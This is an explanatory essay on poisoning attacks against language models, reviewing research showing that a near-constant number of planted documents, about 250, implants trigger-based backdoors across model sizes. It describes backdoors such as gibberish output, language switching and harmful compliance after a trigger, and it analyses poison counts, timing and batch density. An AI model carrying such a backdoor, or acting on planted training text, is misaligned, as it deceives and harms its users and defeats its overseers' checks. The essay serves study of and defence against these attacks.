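# Small Numbers of Poisoned Documents and the Behaviours They Implant in Language Models

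## Training data, backdoors and poisoning

Data poisoning means planting documents in a machine-learning model's training data to change how the model behaves. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 documents were enough to implant a hidden behaviour in both small models and much larger ones. This result goes against the intuition that a few hundred documents would have little effect among the hundreds of billions or even trillions of words that large language models learn from. The wider claim that huge corpora suppress rare traits relies on the same intuition.

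### How a model learns from text

A language model operates on tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Training adjusts the parameters so that the token which really does come next gets a higher probability. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and parameters $\theta$, training pushes up the sum

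$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

which adds together the log-probability of each token given everything before it. This is the form in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), and it is standard. Nothing in it separates a trustworthy document from a planted one. Both enter the sum in the same way.

Developers update a model's parameters once per batch of text. For each batch they compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters would most improve predictions on that batch. They then move the parameters slightly in that direction. This move is called a gradient step, and the learning rate sets its length. The pretraining run in *Closing the Loop* (2026) took 100,000 steps on batches of 2,097,152 tokens, about 210 billion tokens in all. If someone scattered 250 poisoned documents at random through a run of that size, only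 about 250 of the batches would contain one, and the remaining steps would use only clean text. In a batch that did contain one, a poisoned document of 1,680 tokens (the average length in Souly and colleagues' main experiment) would make up less than a thousandth of the text.

The learning rate changes during training, so a document's effect can depend on when it appears. For a model of 8 billion parameters, *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) uses a maximum rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a minimum of 3 × 10⁻⁶ in the first stage of training, then 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 1 × 10⁻⁶ in the next two stages. Training steps in those later stages are therefore much smaller than at the first stage's peak.

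### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, most of it from the web. A pretrained model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore add post-training, the later stages that turn it into an assistant or agent.

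Post-training usually combines several methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues to train the model to predict tokens, but on example prompts with good answers, and only the answer tokens count towards the loss. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labelled, and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a second model trained to predict human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right.

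The stages differ greatly in size. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented the whole sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages followed, one on 100 billion tokens of selected material and one on 50 or 100 billion tokens to let the models handle longer texts. SFT, DPO and RL came last. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the family's post-training data at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining text.

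Who can tamper with a model's training data depends partly on the stage of training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies often check and curate their post-training data by hand, but a pretraining set is too large to verify document by document.

### Poisoned documents, triggers and backdoors

A poisoned document is a training document that someone has planted to change how the model behaves. All other training data counts as clean, even a web page full of honest mistakes. Planting a document is not especially hard, since anyone can publish on the web. Zhang and colleagues cite a conservative estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for the edits to appear in the periodic copies that end up in training sets.

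The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts poisoning attacks by their aim. Availability poisoning makes the whole model worse. Targeted poisoning changes the output on a few chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning changes the output when the input contains a trigger.

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The trigger is often a fixed string of characters, but it can be any feature of the input that the model can detect. Researchers have used sentence structures, writing styles, punctuation marks, and references to events after the model's release. The training data pairs the trigger with the planted behaviour often enough for the model to learn the association. Its behaviour on ordinary text stays the same.

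Zhang and colleagues implanted three backdoors of this sort. The first made the model produce gibberish (a "denial-of-service" attack), the second made it repeat the contents of its prompt, which might be confidential, and the third was meant to make it comply with harmful requests. They also tried what they call belief manipulation, using poisoned documents that had no trigger. These documents asserted a falsehood, for instance that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile, or favoured one brand of printer over another.

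People often use "poisoning" for both backdoors and false beliefs, but the two work differently. A backdoor affects only prompts that contain its trigger, and someone who does not know the trigger is unlikely to find it by chance. A false belief can affect every user who asks about the subject, so it is easier to notice. It also has to compete with whatever the clean data contain on the same question.

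### How researchers measure a backdoor

For gibberish the usual measure is perplexity. Take a text of $N$ tokens and let a language model assign a probability to each of them in turn. The perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

or, put loosely, one divided by the probability of a typical token. If every token had one chance in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Fluent prose scores low because each word is fairly predictable from the ones before it, and a string of random tokens scores very high. Zhang and colleagues used a separate model as judge and counted an answer as gibberish above 100, which means that the typical token had a probability below 1%. Souly and colleagues compared outputs with and without the trigger instead. They took a rise of more than 50 as a sign of visibly damaged text and hence of a working backdoor.

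Other behaviours are either present or absent in a response. Researchers measure these by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the implanted behaviour. If it does so on 270 of 300 triggered prompts, the ASR is 90%. A high ASR alone doesn't show that the trigger causes the behaviour, since a model that misbehaved on every prompt would score 100%. Researchers therefore also report clean accuracy, which *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) defines as performance on unmodified samples. Souly and colleagues added a stricter check, using strings that resemble the trigger to test whether the model responds to the trigger itself or to anything odd-looking.

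Many of these experiments implant behaviours that seem almost pointless, such as producing gibberish or suddenly switching from English to German. Researchers can track these behaviours while pretraining is still under way because they are abnormal at every stage. A backdoor for harmful compliance can only be tested after developers have trained the model to refuse, since a model fresh from pretraining will continue a harmful text with more harmful text whether or not the trigger is present. As a result, the best-measured backdoors are also among the simplest, which limits how far the results should be generalised to subtler behaviours.

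A backdoor can leave ordinary benchmark scores unchanged because the questions do not contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues gave the language-switching backdoor to Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and it scored within one percentage point of the clean model on eight standard tests of language and reasoning. The largest difference was a fall of 1.0 points on a logic test. The researchers' own run of the clean model on that test differed from the published score by 1.5 points, so noise would hide damage this small. Zhang and colleagues also found that, without the trigger, models with the gibberish backdoor produced text with no higher perplexity than unpoisoned models did. By contrast, NIST notes that ordinary performance metrics usually expose availability poisoning, because it makes the whole model worse.

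### Research before 2024

Poisoning predates large language models. NIST dates the first known attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and spam filters were another early target. Backdoor attacks on image classifiers appeared in 2017. Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of the training images and relabelled those images as a class they chose, so the classifier assigned any image with the patch to that class. Chen and colleagues, working at the same time, blended the trigger into the training data. Attacks on small language models followed, and by 2023 researchers had turned to post-training. According to Souly and colleagues, Wan and colleagues needed as few as 100 poisoned instruction-tuning examples to make a model treat arbitrary words and phrases as negative, while Rando and Tramèr poisoned the preference data used to train a reward model.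 Attacks on pretraining remained largely too expensive to study.

### Poison count and poisoning rate

There are two ways to say how much poison a training set contains. The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned documents. The poisoning rate is their share of the training data, usually in tokens. If $k$ is the count, $\ell$ the average length of a poisoned document and $D$ the total number of training tokens, then

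$$\text{poisoning rate} = \frac{k\,\ell}{D}$$

In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. At the standard setting, the smallest model (600 million parameters) had 12 billion training tokens, and the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of them. The largest model (13 billion parameters) had 260 billion training tokens, and the same 250 documents made up 0.00016%.

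Earlier work mostly measured poisoning as a share of the training data rather than as a number of documents. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) recorded the amount of poisoned data in each study as a percentage, and Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who could poison 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. Using a percentage implies that an attack's success depends on the poisoned share. If it does, an attacker has to plant more documents whenever developers enlarge the corpus, so a larger corpus is harder to poison. If success depends on the number of documents instead, a larger corpus is no harder to poison, and the planted documents are harder to find in it.

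To separate the two, an experiment has to change one while holding the other constant. The usual relation between model size and data matters here. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) studied how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training text. After training over 400 models, they concluded that the number of training tokens should double whenever the size of the model doubles. They tested the rule on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size, after training with the same amount of computation on four times as much data. The rule implies roughly 20 tokens per parameter, and researchers call a model with that ratio Chinchilla-optimal.

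When $D$ is 20 times the number of parameters and the number of poisoned documents is fixed, the poisoning rate halves each time the model doubles in size. The table shows this for the four model sizes that Souly and colleagues trained. Its last column gives the number of poisoned documents an attacker would need to keep the rate at the smallest model's level.

| Parameters | Training tokens at 20 per parameter | Poisoning rate with 250 documents | Documents needed to hold the rate at 0.0035% |
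|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

Zhang and colleagues could not have detected this difference because they trained models of every size on the same 100 billion tokens. Poisoning 0.1% of the data therefore meant 100 million poisoned tokens for every model.

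Commercial models are now trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that recent production systems use hundreds to thousands. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model used about 850. In its pretraining data, 250 documents of the same length would make up about 0.000007% of the tokens, less than a twentieth of the lowest rate at which Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack succeeded. Anthropic, whose researchers ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear how far the pattern will hold as models grow.

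## The argument that large corpora suppress rare traits

The intuition that a few hundred documents should be lost in a huge corpus applies to any rare feature of the training text, planted or not. Put as strongly as possible, the argument behind it has four premises:

1. A document's influence on a trained model depends on its share of the corpus.
2. As corpora grow, the share of a rare variant falls.
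3. Below some share, a variant leaves no lasting mark on a model's behaviour.
4. What leaves no mark on a model does not pass to later models.

The conclusion is that large corpora keep common traits stable from one model to the next and lose rare ones.

A variant here means any difference in training text that could make one model behave differently from another. It is heritable if models trained later acquire it too. The conclusion matters beyond security because natural selection can only act on heritable differences.

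This argument is reconstructed from research on human culture, a Victorian dispute about heredity and the way poisoning researchers measured their attacks. None of the works discussed here combines these into a single claim about AI models. The premises give reasons to expect the loss of rare traits, but the other half of the conclusion, that common traits remain stable, needs a separate argument. The theory of cultural evolution includes one.

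### Noisy copying and the majority rule

In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, Henrich and Boyd (2002) showed mathematically that traditions could last even if people copy each other inaccurately. They were answering the cognitive anthropologists Sperber, Atran and Boyer, who had argued that people copy too inaccurately for copying to explain lasting traditions, because a learner has to infer an idea from what someone does and often gets it wrong. Henrich and Boyd accepted this account of learning for the sake of argument.

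In their model everyone holds one of two ideas, A or B, and a fraction $q$ of the population holds A. A learner who watches someone infers the wrong idea with probability $u$. If each learner watches one person and adopts whatever idea they infer, the fraction holding A in the next generation is

$$q' = (1-2u)\,q + u$$

Henrich and Boyd set $u$ at 0.2, a very high error rate, since at 0.5 learners would be choosing at random. Under this rule, the population's distance from an even split shrinks by 40% every generation, so any tradition soon disappears.

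They then changed the rule. Each learner now watches $n$ people, makes an error-prone inference about each, and adopts the idea that seems most common among them. The chance of inferring A from any one person is $p = q(1-u) + (1-q)u$, and the fraction holding A becomes

$$q' = \sum_{i>n/2} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

If everyone in the population holds B and each learner watches ten people with the same error rate, only about 2% of learners wrongly adopt A, a tenth of the individual error rate. For each rule, the table shows what happens to an idea that starts out rare. Its calculations split ties evenly, which reproduces Henrich and Boyd's 2%.

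| Generation | Holders of A, copying one person | Holders of A, copying the majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 26% | 5.7% |
| 2 | 36% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 41% | 3.1% |

Noise alone makes the rare idea, A, more common, because B has many holders and some of those who learn from them pick up A by mistake. Only the majority rule makes A rarer, and even then new errors keep it at just under 3%.

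More sources make the majority more reliable. At an error rate of 0.3, a learner who follows ten people in a population that all holds B ends up with A about 10% of the time. With twenty people, the figure is about 3%. This effect might carry over to language models. If documents take the place of people, a bigger corpus looks like a bigger sample, and common traits should become more secure as the corpus grows.

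The step depends on learners adopting the majority view, however, and having many sources does not by itself make anyone do that. Henrich and Boyd defend the rule as a fact about human psychology, citing experiments on conformity. Language models learn by a different rule. Suppose that in some context a fraction $q$ of the training documents continue with A and the rest with B. If the model gives A the probability $p$, the average log-probability that training pushes up is

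$$q \log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

and this is highest when $p = q$. A model that fitted the data perfectly would therefore give a continuation found in 1% of cases a probability of 1%. The rare continuation would disappear only if someone set the model always to output its most probable token.

The two ideas in the model also compete, since nobody can hold both. A planted response and an ordinary one may not compete in this way. If the trigger never appears in the clean data, every training example that contains it trains the language model to give the planted response, however small a share of the corpus those examples are.

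Sources also don't have to count equally. In another version of the model, people with idea A are twice as successful as the rest, and learners prefer to watch successful people. A then spreads despite the pull of the majority. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues note that developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training corpora, so text planted there would have a larger share of training than its share of the web.

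Population size can even work the other way. In a further model, Henrich and Boyd had everyone try to copy the single most skilled person. Copies fall short of the original by $\alpha$ on the most likely outcome, but they vary, with a spread of $\beta$, and now and then one turns out better. Average skill then changes each generation by

$$-\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

where $N$ is the number of learners. If $\alpha$ is five times $\beta$, skill rises in a population of more than about 83 learners and falls in a smaller one. A large population helps here because it is more likely to contain a rare improvement, which everyone then tries to copy. Henrich has used this mechanism to explain how Tasmania lost technology over the last 8,000 years after its population shrank. So whether a large population suppresses rare variants or spreads them depends on how its members learn.

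### Blending inheritance

Biologists had argued about the fate of rare variants long before this. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin, in *The Origin of Species* (1867), his review of Darwin's book, objected that natural selection could not preserve a useful trait that first appeared in a single animal. He called such an animal a "sport" and assumed that its young would be intermediate between it and the ordinary type, an assumption now known as blending inheritance.

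Take a hare born with legs 8 millimetres longer than average. It has to mate with an ordinary hare, so its young have legs 4 millimetres longer than average. They mate with ordinary hares in turn, and the excess falls to 2 millimetres and then to 1. In general, an initial deviation $d$ shrinks after $g$ generations to

$$\frac{d}{2^{g}}$$

After ten generations the extra length is less than a hundredth of a millimetre, which is too small for selection by predators to act on. Jenkin applied the same reasoning to an animal with twice the usual chance of survival and calculated that its advantage would fall to an eighth by the third generation of descendants. His calculation contained an error, which A. S. Davis pointed out in *Nature* in 1871, but the halving still follows from blending.

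Blending destroys the differences between individuals. In a population of constant size, each hare leaves two surviving young on average, so the number of descendants doubles as the deviation halves. After ten generations, about a thousand hares each have a trace of the extra length, and the traces still add up to 8 millimetres, so the population average has not changed. If the parents deviate from the average by $x$ and $y$, their young deviate by $(x+y)/2$. When mates pair at random, this has half the variance of $x$ or $y$, so blending halves the heritable variance in every generation. If training worked like this, a planted document would still change the model a little, but too little in any one place for anyone to notice.

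Jenkin also worried about chance. In his example, a million animals are born and ten thousand survive, so an ordinary animal has one chance in a hundred of surviving and the sport has one in fifty. The sport will probably die before it breeds, however useful its trait. But this argument applies to a single animal. If 250 animals had the same trait, and each independently had one chance in fifty, the probability of losing them all would be $0.98^{250}$, or about 0.6%. That probability doesn't depend on the size of the rest of the population, provided the same fraction of it survives.

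Elsewhere in the review, Jenkin does give numbers a direct role. He imagines two varieties of 7,000 animals each, one with a chance of survival that is better by one part in 7,000. One extra animal in the other variety makes the odds equal again. In his words, "an advantage in numbers counts for weight, even as an advantage in structure". This is similar to premise 1, in which a variant's influence depends on its share of the whole.

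Jenkin also recognised that his argument depended on a sport's advantage being diluted in its descendants. He conceded that if every descendant kept the advantage in full, the descendants would soon replace the old species entirely, but he thought this contrary to ordinary experience. The University of Utah's reading guide *Jenkin's "swamping" argument* explains that the Mendelian theory that replaced blending treats hereditary material as particulate. Parents pass on discrete units, so a trait can skip a generation or stay rare without being diluted. Jenkin's objection failed because he had the mechanism of heredity wrong, and anyone who applies it to language models has to show that training blends documents as he thought heredity blended parents' traits.

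Training on a large corpus does not obviously suppress rare traits. A gradient step adds together the contributions of all the text in a batch, but these cancel only where they push the model's predictions in opposite directions. The contribution of a document on a subject that nothing else in the batch covers may therefore lose very little when averaged with the rest.

### Poisoning budgets as percentages

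Premise 1 appeared in poisoning research as the convention of setting the attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues mostly used 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker targeting Olmo 3 would need about 3.5 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

In October 2025 Souly and colleagues wrote that existing work on pretraining poisoning assumed a fixed percentage of poisoned data, and pointed out that this assumption implies a falling practical risk as models grow. Not all poisoning research used percentages, since Wan and colleagues had counted their poisoned examples. The percentage was also an untested choice of unit, because nobody had pretrained models on corpora of very different sizes while holding the number of poisoned documents fixed.

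Whether the amount of poison is given as a percentage or as a number of tokens greatly affects how people read a result. Zhang and colleagues found that their gibberish backdoor still had a measurable effect after post-training when only 0.001% of the training tokens were poisoned. They trained on 100 billion tokens, so that share was a million tokens, or roughly 600 documents of 1,680 tokens each. To do the same to Olmo 3, an attacker would need 59 million tokens if the percentage is what matters, but still only a million if the number of tokens is.

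There was already a reason to doubt that attacks get harder with scale. Larger models usually train on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but they also learn from fewer examples, as Souly and colleagues note. Only an experiment could show which effect was larger. When Souly and colleagues ran one, the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant.

### Three senses of dilution

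"Dilution" can mean that the model is less likely to learn a behaviour, that the behaviour is weaker once learned, or that the model loses it faster afterwards. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

To test whether clean data prevents a model from learning a backdoor, researchers train models on the same poisoned documents with different amounts of clean text and check which models learn the behaviour at all. If clean data diluted the poison, a corpus twice as large would need more poisoned documents before the backdoor appeared.

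A model can also acquire a behaviour but show it only weakly. It might switch to German on 40% of triggered prompts instead of 95%, or produce text that is only slightly garbled. Counting attacks only as successes or failures would hide this, so researchers have to report the attack success rate or the size of the rise in perplexity.

Souly and colleagues separately studied what happens to a backdoor once the poisoned documents stop. They resumed pretraining Pythia from a checkpoint halfway through and trained it on mixtures of clean and poisoned text until the language-switching backdoor worked on almost every triggered prompt. They then continued for at least 1,700 steps on clean text alone. The success rate slowly fell, but at different rates in three models that had started at almost the same level. One dropped faster than another at first but later had the higher success rate. With only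 three cases, the researchers drew no conclusion about the cause. The result shows that a high success rate straight after poisoning is a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last.

When poisoned documents are scattered through a training run, forgetting can look like a failure to learn. With 250 poisoned documents, one appears about every 48 million tokens in Souly and colleagues' smallest standard run, which has 12 billion tokens, and about every billion tokens in their 260-billion-token run. The larger model therefore trains on far more clean text between poisoned documents, which gives it more opportunity to forget each one.

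A toy calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each poisoned document has an effect $a$, the effects add up, and clean text wears them away at a constant rate $\lambda$ per token. If $k$ documents fall at random in a run of $D$ tokens, the expected effect at the end is

$$a\,k\;\frac{1-e^{-\lambda D}}{\lambda D}$$

When forgetting is slow compared with the length of the run, the fraction is close to 1 and the effect is close to $ak$, so only the number of documents matters. When forgetting is fast, the effect is close to $ak/(\lambda D)$, which, for documents of a given length, is proportional to their share of the corpus, as premise 1 requires.

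Invented rates of forgetting can illustrate the scale. If training on clean text halved an effect every 10 billion tokens, 250 documents would have about one-twelfth as much effect in the 260-billion-token run as in the 12-billion-token run. If halving took a trillion tokens, the effect would be about 8% smaller in the longer run. Real training is more complicated, because the learning rate changes, effects may not add up, and larger models may learn more from each document. Still, the calculation suggests that premise 1 could hold for behaviours that models forget quickly and fail for ones they retain.

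### What would count against each premise

Under Premise 1, the influence of planted documents depends on their share of the corpus. The most direct test is to hold their number fixed and add clean data. If the behaviour is just as strong in the larger corpus, share is not what matters. The reverse test holds the share fixed and changes the number of planted documents. If the behaviour is stronger with more of them, that would also count against the premise. Neither test settles the question for every kind of content. Clean data often includes claims that contradict or compete with a rare factual claim, so adding more of it can weaken that claim's influence.

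The falling share in premise 2 follows from arithmetic if the number of documents carrying a variant stays fixed. But people repost and quote text, and developers sometimes give a source more weight. A variant whose copies multiply as fast as the web grows will keep its share. If counts of a phrase or claim in successive versions of a corpus showed a steady or rising share, that would be evidence against the premise for that variant.

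A behaviour that lasts at a share below any proposed threshold would refute premise 3. If the number of poisoned documents determines success, such cases should be easy to produce, because adding clean text can lower the share indefinitely without changing that number. The premise is about lasting marks, so the behaviour must also survive later training. The absence of the behaviour on ordinary prompts does not support the premise, because a backdoor would not show up on those prompts either.

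A variant can reach a later model without passing through an earlier one, so premise 4 may fail even though it looks almost true by definition. Web corpora overlap from one year to the next, and Zhang and colleagues point out that an edit caught in one of Wikipedia's periodic copies becomes "a piece of internet history". A document that had no effect on this year's model could affect next year's if that model learns more from each example. A model might also pass on a trait that never showed in its own behaviour. In either case, the evidence against the premise would be a later model with a trait that careful testing had failed to find in the model before it.

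## How many poisoned documents it takes

To test whether a document's influence depends on its share of the corpus (premise 1), Souly and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which gave eight pairings of model size and corpus size. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and ran every combination three times with different random seeds, which set such things as a model's starting parameters. This produced 72 models.

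The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger. At intervals during training, the researchers used 300 passages of ordinary text to measure how much the trigger raised perplexity, so they could see when each backdoor appeared and how strong it was at the end.

### Gibberish at four model sizes

No model reliably learned the backdoor from 100 poisoned documents, but every model learned it from 250 and from 500. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, over the threshold of 50. Souly and colleagues tested no numbers between 100 and 250, so the minimum for this behaviour may be well below 250.

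The table gives approximate readings from the charts that Anthropic published for the runs with 250 documents and the standard amount of text.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Point in training at which gibberish began | Poisoned documents read by then | Rise in perplexity by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 75% | 190 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 45% | 110 | 410 to 520 |
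| 7 billion | 140 billion | 55 to 60% | 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 55 to 60% | 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |

The smallest model learned the backdoor last and most weakly, even though the poisoned share of its training text was about 22 times the largest model's. If that share decided the outcome, the smallest model should have learned first. With 500 poisoned documents, the differences between model sizes nearly disappeared. All four models began to produce gibberish after a fifth to a quarter of training, when they had seen 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the final rise in perplexity was between about 355 and 460 for each.

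The 250-document runs had twice as much clean text between poisoned documents as the 500-document runs. Yet in the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, gibberish began after nearly the same number of poisoned documents in both. The 100-document runs may have failed because they ended after about as many poisoned documents as it took for learning to start in the others.

Results were similar when the amount of clean text varied for a model of the same size. The 600-million-parameter model began to produce gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether its corpus had 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. The 2-billion-parameter model did so after 100 to 200, with corpora of 20 to 80 billion tokens. If the required number rose in proportion to the corpus, it would have been four times as high in the longest runs as in the shortest.

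These counts include only documents that reach the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training corpus. At that rate, someone would have to plant text on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through. The number of pages depends on how developers collect and filter web text, and does not rise just because the finished corpus is larger.

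### Poisoning rate, batch density and timing

Full pretraining runs cost too much to repeat for every factor that might matter, so Souly and colleagues studied these factors in resumed runs of Pythia, using the backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. Each training batch contained 1,024 sequences of text. The researchers could choose how many batches contained poison and what share of each of those batches was poisoned.

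One set of runs lasted 300 steps, with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. After the same number of poisoned sequences, the attack success rate was about the same across this fiftyfold range, even though runs with a lower poisoning rate took longer to reach that number and trained on more clean text along the way.

The Pythia experiment is good evidence about the rate over a short stretch of training but weaker evidence about a whole pretraining run. Its 300 steps cover about 630 million tokens, while the 250 poisoned documents in the largest model's training data were about a billion tokens apart. The experiment was therefore too short to reveal any forgetting that takes a billion tokens to appear.

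The frequency of poisoned batches (every step, every second step or every fifth) also made little difference for a given number of poisoned sequences. But the model needed more poisoned sequences when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch. The researchers tested shares of 10%, 25% and 50%.

The likely reason is that a model takes only one gradient step per batch, however many poisoned sequences are in it. 1,000 poisoned sequences therefore produce about ten steps at 10% density, but only about two at 50%. All the sequences in a batch act on the same version of the model, so they push its parameters in much the same direction, and the learning rate limits how far a single step can go. When the same sequences are in separate batches, each step starts from a model that the previous one has already changed. Souly and colleagues hypothesise that a model needs a certain number of successive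 steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. Denser batches did slightly reduce the number of steps needed.

In the main pretraining runs, it is hard to separate the number of poisoned documents from the number of gradient steps that include one, since most of the scattered documents were probably alone in their batch. The near-constant quantity could therefore be the number of poisoned steps. The two numbers are effectively the same for an attacker whose documents end up scattered through a huge corpus.

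The researchers also varied how much clean text Pythia had been trained on before the poisoning began. They took versions of the model from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its original 143,000-step training and trained each on the same entirely poisoned batches, at the same low learning rate. All three had a high attack success rate after four batches, although the last version had been trained on four times as much clean text as the first. The results were similar at the learning rates of Pythia's original training, but noisier for the earliest version.

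Four full batches contain 4,096 poisoned sequences, many times the 250 documents that were enough in the main runs. The behaviour and learning rate differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they fit the idea that packing poison into a few steps wastes most of it. The figure of 250 also applies only to one behaviour in one training set-up.

### Fine-tuning with a hundred times more clean data

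Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so researchers can vary the amount of clean data over a wider range. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The dataset contained ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers, harmful requests paired with refusals, and poisoned examples, which paired a harmful request and the trigger with a compliant answer. The number of poisoned examples the attack needed hardly changed as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

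The researchers always used as many refusals as poisoned examples, so the hundredfold growth came entirely from ordinary instructions, which have little bearing on how a model should answer a harmful request. The experiment therefore did not test whether a hundred times as many refusals would have made the backdoor harder to plant.

The backdoor was fairly precise. One model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that had the trigger and with none that lacked it. It refused 93% of harmful requests that had a similar-looking string instead. Its score on an easy science test fell from 95% before fine-tuning to 75% after. The poisoned examples do not seem to have caused this drop, because a model fine-tuned without any fell to 50%. Part of the drop occurred because the fine-tuned models often failed to answer with the letter of a multiple-choice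 option.

The researchers then used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to repeat the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo. The amount of clean data again mattered little, although this model needed more poisoned examples than Llama did. OpenAI does not disclose the service's training method, so the researchers could not establish why. They also trained GPT-3.5-turbo to have the language-switching backdoor, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 questions and answers. For all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They ran most settings only two or three times, and many at the largest size only once, so they could have missed small differences between the datasets.

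The learning rate had a much clearer effect. With 1,000 examples in the dataset, 20 poisoned ones were enough to pass 80% at the highest learning rate tested, but it took 90 at one-sixteenth of that rate. Llama showed the same tendency. This makes sense if each poisoned example contributes one step, because the model needs more steps when each one is shorter. The number of poisoned examples needed is therefore nearly constant only for a given way of training.

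The order of the training examples also mattered, and random mixing worked best for Llama. When the poisoned examples all came at the end, 100 or more were still effective, but 20 were not. The model needed fewer poisoned examples after training on 1,000 clean examples than after training on 10,000. Earlier clean data therefore made this backdoor harder to plant, which was not the case for Pythia, and Souly and colleagues have no good explanation. They give conflicting accounts of poisoning at the start, writing in the text that 20 examples were enough but in a chart caption that it was mostly ineffective. Poison at the end did much worse when the learning rate fell towards zero over the run, because the last steps were too small to teach the model anything.

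### The fitted curves

To see how fast the required number grows, Souly and colleagues used symbolic regression, in which a program searches through many possible formulas for a simple one that fits the data. For the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, with $k$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$, it found

$$\text{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}$$

With no poison the exponent is 1 and the success rate is $2/n$, which is close to zero. Each poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, and as the exponent approaches zero the success rate approaches 100%. Solving for the number of examples that gives 80% yields

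$$k = \frac{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{\ln(n/2)}{\ln(1/0.8)}\right)}{\ln(1/0.9)}$$

The number of poisoned examples required grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, which increases extremely slowly. Going from 1,000 examples to a million would add only about seven to the number required. The table compares this growth with what an attacker would need if poisoning required a constant share of the data.

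| Examples in the dataset | Poisoned examples for 80% success on the fitted curve | Their share of the dataset | Poisoned examples needed at a constant 3.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 3.2% | 32 |
| 10,000 | 35 | 0.35% | 320 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 0.037% | 3,200 |

On this curve, a hundred times more data raises the number of poisoned examples required by about a sixth. The curve's absolute numbers are less reliable. It gives a threshold of 32 to 37 poisoned examples for 80%, but the models in the experiments passed 80% at 50 to 90. The curve is best used as evidence that the requirement grows slowly, with the thresholds taken from the experiments.

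The Llama curve has a similar form:

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\; n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

It puts 80% success at about 30 poisoned examples for a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 for one of 100,000. It also has a ceiling of 86%, although one of the actual models complied with 96% of triggered requests. For Pythia the search produced a formula without $n$ at all:

$$\text{ASR} = 0.0047^{\,0.37^{k}}$$

$k$ is evidently the number of poisoned batches, because the formula gives 90% at $k = 4$, which matches the four batches that were enough in the experiment.

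Souly and colleagues warn that many formulas can fit data over a limited range, and that the best fit depends on which mathematical operations the fitting program may use. A double logarithm and a very small power of $n$ would look almost the same between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, but would diverge over the far larger range between a fine-tuning set and a pretraining corpus. Extending these curves to pretraining would therefore be a guess.

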